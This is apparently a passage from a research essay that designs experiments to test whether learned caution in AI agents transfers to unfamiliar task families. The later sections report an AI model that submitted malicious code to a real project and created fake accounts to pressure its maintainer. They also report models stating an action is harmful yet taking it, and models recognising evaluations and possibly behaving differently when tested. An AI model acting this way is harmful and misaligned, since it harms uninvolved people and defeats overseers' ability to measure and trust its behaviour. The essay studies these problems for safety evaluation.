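Each task offers a safe option and an unfamiliar one. The agent sees a record of ten uses of the safe option, all of which scored 0, and a record of zero to six uses of the unfamiliar option, then chooses once. As before, a good option wins 80% of the time and a bad one 20%. A loss scores −1 and a win scores a prize *g*, which varies between 0.2 and 5 so that every agent learns what a prize means. The position and appearance of both options also vary, so only the records show which one is safe.

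Half of the unfamiliar options are good in the neutral networks' training, compared with one in ten in the skewed networks' training. Each skewed network is paired with a neutral network that starts from the same weights and trains on the same families for the same number of episodes. Each network predicts the reward of both options, and the agent takes the option with the higher predicted reward.

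The third agent uses a pessimistic decision rule and needs no further training. It draws ten of the neutral networks at random and rates each option by the average of the two lowest predictions, much like the *k*-of-*N* rule of Mohammedalamen and colleagues. Because the networks are neutral, any extra caution must come from the rule. Applying the same rule to the skewed networks shows whether the rule's caution adds to the caution those networks already have.

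The experimenter also varies the number of training families (4, 16 or 64) and their range, which is either narrow (all mechanical devices) or wide (devices, foods, paths and trading partners). With two levels of skew, that makes 12 conditions. Training 20 networks in each condition makes 240 in total, half as many as Goddard and colleagues trained to map how the number and range of tasks interact. The total number of episodes stays the same, so networks with more families don't get more practice.

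An ideal learner would not need many training families to learn the skew. Suppose it is unsure whether the skew holds in every family or only in some. By Laplace's rule of succession, after *F* families that all had the skew, the chance that the next one has it is (*F* + 1)/(*F* + 2). If half the options are good in families without the skew, then after 4 training families the learner expects 17% of the options in a new family to be good, falling to 12% after 16 and 11% after 64. So if caution in real networks rises steeply between 4 and 64 families, the cause is how the networks generalise, not a lack of evidence about the skew.

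### Held-out families at four distances

The experimenter keeps whole families out of training and sorts them by what is new about them.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Good options win 70% of the time and bad ones 30% |
| Appearance | Doors or mushrooms take the place of levers |
| Structure | The agent decides how much to stake, or its choice leads to a second choice |
| Kind of harm | A loss removes the safe option from later rounds instead of costing a point |

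Most held-out families should change only one of these four things, because when a family changes them all, we can't tell which change caused a failure. A few should still change all four, since real tasks often will. Parameters should change in both directions. Goddard and colleagues found that networks trained on a wide enough range of linear tasks of one fixed size also handled smaller ones, but that doesn't guarantee they would handle larger ones.

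A new kind of harm must still reduce the agent's total reward, or a reward-maximising agent has no reason to avoid it. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) lists six ways to change the risk in a task for language-model agents: how harmful the action is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can review the action first, and whether anyone can undo it. Removing the review step made 52.3% of previously safe responses unsafe. Review and reversibility would therefore be good factors to vary first.

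### Measuring caution before and after evidence

The experimenter first applies the prize test from the previous section to an unfamiliar option with an empty record. If *g* is the smallest prize for which an expected-reward agent takes the option, the agent gives "good" these odds:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{4-g}{4g-1}.$$

An ideal neutral agent has a threshold of 1 (even odds), and an ideal skewed agent has a threshold of 2.85 (odds of 1 to 9). If the trained networks don't come close to these values on their training families, the experiment stops because there is no learned caution to test.

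In a held-out family, the amount of caution that carried over is

$$T = \frac{\ln(\text{odds}_\text{neutral}/\text{odds}_\text{skewed})}{\ln 9},$$

which is 1 if all of it did and 0 if none did. Suppose the neutral network's threshold for a strange door is 1.2 and its skewed twin's is 1.8. Their odds are 0.74 and 0.35, so *T* is 0.33, and a third of the caution has carried over. The neutral twin is needed because a network may hesitate at strange pictures for reasons that have nothing to do with the skew.

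The experimenter then shows both twins the same record of wins and losses and measures the thresholds again. Ideal agents would have these:

| Net wins seen | Neutral agent | Skewed agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The difference between the thresholds shrinks from 1.85 to 0.11, which is washout. But each win multiplies both agents' odds by four, so the neutral agent's odds stay nine times as high and *T* doesn't change. *T* can therefore help show whether caution fades at the right rate. If *T* falls as wins accumulate, the skewed network's caution is fading faster than Bayes' rule implies, and if *T* rises, it is fading too slowly. If both twins tend to discount later evidence, the effect on *T* would mostly cancel out.

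The formula changes for families with other win rates. If a family has a new structure, the experimenter has to work through every possible history to calculate the ideal choices, so these families must be small.

### Predictions to write down in advance

The table gives the smallest prize each hypothesis predicts an agent will accept when only the appearance of the options is new. The first four rows describe the skewed agent.

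| Hypothesis | Training families | New family, no evidence | New family, two net wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cautious prior | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0.71 |
| Cautious prior about the training families only | 2.85 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Heuristic tied to appearance | Roughly 2.85 | Varies with surface details | Varies with surface details |
| Fallback to the safe option | Roughly 2.85 | Refuses at any prize | Refuses at any prize |
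| Pessimistic rule on neutral networks | About 1 | Above 1 if the networks disagree | Falls if they come to agree |

The pessimistic agent should show no special caution on its training families, because well-trained networks agree there. If the pessimistic and skewed agents are equally cautious in a new family, an experimenter can again tell them apart by offering the opposite bet, which only the skewed agent should accept.

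The results on linear tasks did not show whether diverse training spreads a skew to new families or erases it. *T* should be higher after diverse training if the skew spreads. If diverse training erases the skew, it should produce networks that learn new families better but show less caution in them.

### Controls

An agent that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score, so some held-out families should contain unfamiliar options that are plainly safe, such as a new device that gives either a prize or nothing. Offering a prize of 5 on an ordinary option also tests for indiscriminate refusal. Any prize above 4 makes even an option known to be bad worth taking, so no belief about whether the option is good or bad can explain a refusal.

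Shang and colleagues built this control into *AURA-Eval*. They stopped recorded agent tasks at a critical moment and had 20 language models supply the next step. Many scenarios came in pairs, one where the agent could do what the user asked safely and one where it couldn't. The strongest commercial models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when a safe way existed and in 27% to 40% when none did. The models rarely refused when a safe way existed, so blanket refusal doesn't explain the 5% to 7% rate.

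The opposite control is a dangerous option that looks familiar. It might have the colour and shape that safe levers often had in training, but a record of five losses in six uses. An agent that goes by appearance rather than evidence will take it.

The experiment needs a competence check because a confused agent can look either bold or cautious. In each held-out family, the agent faces some choices at a prize of 1 that have the same right answer under either prior, such as whether to take an option that has won all six of its tries or lost all six. If the agent gets more than a tenth of these wrong, its other choices in that family aren't evidence about caution. The experimenter should exclude such families before looking at the caution results, and report how many were excluded, since a confused agent can do harm too.

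An agent's failure to open an unfamiliar drawer isn't a sign of caution if the agent can't open it. Checking that agents are able to do the unseen tasks may exclude many families of task. Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, includes a test in which agents train on some families and then face others. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) report a success rate of just over 50% on the unseen families. The agent in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) performed well on its training tasks but failed to generalise to the five held-out ones. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), more diverse training environments helped, but entirely new ones remained hard for every method tested.

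The last control is to check whether the pictures leak the answer. A simple classifier should be unable to predict from the pictures alone whether an option is good. A second check is to run each family twice with the same pictures but with good and bad swapped. Training and test families may also share an accidental cue. If every unfamiliar option carries a question mark, the networks may have learned to avoid question marks. An empty record is also a shared cue, but a legitimate one, because it is what makes an option unfamiliar. A network that simply avoids empty records would look cautious at first, but it could be identified because it would refuse even large prizes.

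### How many families are enough?

The experiment could count a task family as a failure if the skewed agent takes the unfamiliar option in more than 5% of episodes when the prize is 2 and it has not yet seen any evidence. At that prize, an ideal skewed agent refuses the option, while an ideal neutral agent takes it.

Now suppose that the experimenter tests ten held-out families and none fails. If a share *f* of all such families would fail, the chance of this result is (1 − *f*)¹⁰. The largest *f* for which that chance is still at least 5% is

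$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

If caution holds in all ten task families tested, the failure rate across families could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 5% requires testing 59 families with no failures, or 93 with one failure.

Running more episodes in each family doesn't help much, because episodes in one family depend on the same generalisation and tend to succeed or fail together. The unit of analysis is therefore the family. An experimenter who ran 1,000 episodes in each of the ten families and treated all 10,000 as independent would wrongly put the limit at 0.03%. Variants from one template also count as one family, even if there are 59 recoloured doors.

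It takes far fewer families to show that some caution carries over. If the skew made no difference in new families, the chance that the skewed networks would be more cautious than their twins in all ten would be only 1 in 1,024. That result would be strong evidence that caution carries over on average, but it wouldn't rule out that caution fails to carry over in a quarter of new families.

Error bars should follow the same principle, so the experimenter should resample whole families. *EVOKE* (2026), a study of agents in text-based household games, calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole games, which keeps all observations of a game together. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested some of its main results on 60 scenarios from three held-out families but resampled individual scenarios. Its intervals therefore describe new scenarios from those three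 families better than they describe new families.

All these calculations assume that the held-out families are a random sample of the families the agent will meet. They are really a sample of what the designers thought of. Someone who never imagined a lever that turns harmful after twenty wins will put it in neither the training set nor the test set. Suppose a fifth of the families in deployment are of kinds the designers would never have produced. Even after 59 clean families, the failure rate could be as high as

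$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 24\%.$$

More families from the same designers would reduce only the first term. It would help to have outsiders write some of the test families without knowing how the agents were trained, and to base others on records of real accidents. The experimenter should also keep a final set of families that nobody uses until the agents are finished, because a family is no longer effectively held out once a team has adjusted its training in response to it.

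### Benchmarks that already hold out whole families

Several existing benchmarks keep whole task families out of training, but too few to show that failures are rare. The last column gives the highest failure rate that would still be possible if an agent passed in every held-out family.

| Benchmark | Training families | Held-out families | Possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, largest version | 45 | 5 | 45% |
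| *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* | 3 | 8 | 31% |
| Games of Lin and colleagues | 5 | 2 | 78% |
| Scenarios of Chen and colleagues | 9 | 3 | 63% |

Lin and colleagues used 256 versions of each of their two test games, which gives a precise score for each game but little evidence about performance on a third game.

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) come closest to the design above in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*. They start by solving a mathematical decision problem, such as managing stock with limited storage. A language model then turns the problem into an interactive task with its own story and tools. The same problem can appear in many settings, so a tester could change a task's appearance without changing its structure. The held-out families differ from the training families at two levels, some with new optimisation problems and others with different kinds of decision or observation.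 The method produced 3,300 environments at a few cents each, so dozens of held-out families may be affordable, although each new family still needs its own solver.

The benchmark would need two changes to measure caution. It scores an agent on a scale from 0, for a simple default policy, to 1, for the best result possible with full information. Anything worse than the default also scores 0, so an agent that can't do better than the default loses nothing by causing a disaster. The first change would be to let scores go below 0. The second would be to set the top of the scale by the best policy for an agent that has seen only the same evidence as the agent being tested, because an agent with full information never has a reason to hesitate.

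### Language models: measure what they do

Describing an unfamiliar door to a language model and asking whether opening it would be wise isn't enough, as an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows. AISI (2026) describes how, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and no harm resulted.

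Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. The model relied on a summary of earlier work, to which they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. With about four additions, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and harm someone. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

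Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the question, and three models showed a clear gap when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real. A questionnaire about caution could therefore give different results depending on its wording, and those results would not necessarily match the model's behavior.

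Other work also suggests that what a model says may not match what it does. *Says Block, Still Acts* gave three open models the same scenarios in two forms, once as a judgement to allow or block an action and once as a choice of action. The models sometimes judged that an action should be blocked and still preferred it. Changing their internal states to push the judgement towards "block" shifted the preferred action less than 11% as much as pushing on the action directly. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in a single simulated setting, models that followed every rule in text could behave riskily once they had tools. In its work on cheating in evaluations, AISI found that models' own reports of prohibited actions were not a reliable check.

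In the lever experiment, a language model should therefore operate the lever through a tool and face the consequences, for instance by losing part of a budget that it needs for later tasks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) similarly made twenty models carry out the tasks they chose. The experimenter can ask a separate copy of the model the question about caution, and record the difference between its answer and the first copy's action as a separate result.

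### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a small network trained on levers, a language model may have a concept of being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Counting how often models mention a test in their reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often they recognise one, because they can recognise a test without mentioning it.

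A model that recognises a test may be more careful than in real use because it thinks someone is watching, or less careful because it thinks nothing is real. Suppose a model recognises 70% of tests and always takes the safe option in those, but takes it only 60% of the time otherwise. It will take the safe option in 88% of tests but only 60% of the time in real use.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem in a larger evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later models suspected this much more often. The investigators therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. All the scenarios are also variations on one kind of attack, so by the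 reasoning above they are closer to one family than to a hundred.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test usually affects a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a "compliance gap", a difference in how readily a model complies between two settings, of more than 1%. A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition, so an experiment has to measure both.

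The experiment can run each task family in several versions, some with obvious signs of a test and others made to look as much like ordinary work as possible. If the model is more cautious when the signs are obvious, its average score overstates its caution in ordinary work. Making the same choices in every version is mildly reassuring, although the model may have recognised them all as tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. A refusal by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the suspicion may have caused the refusal.
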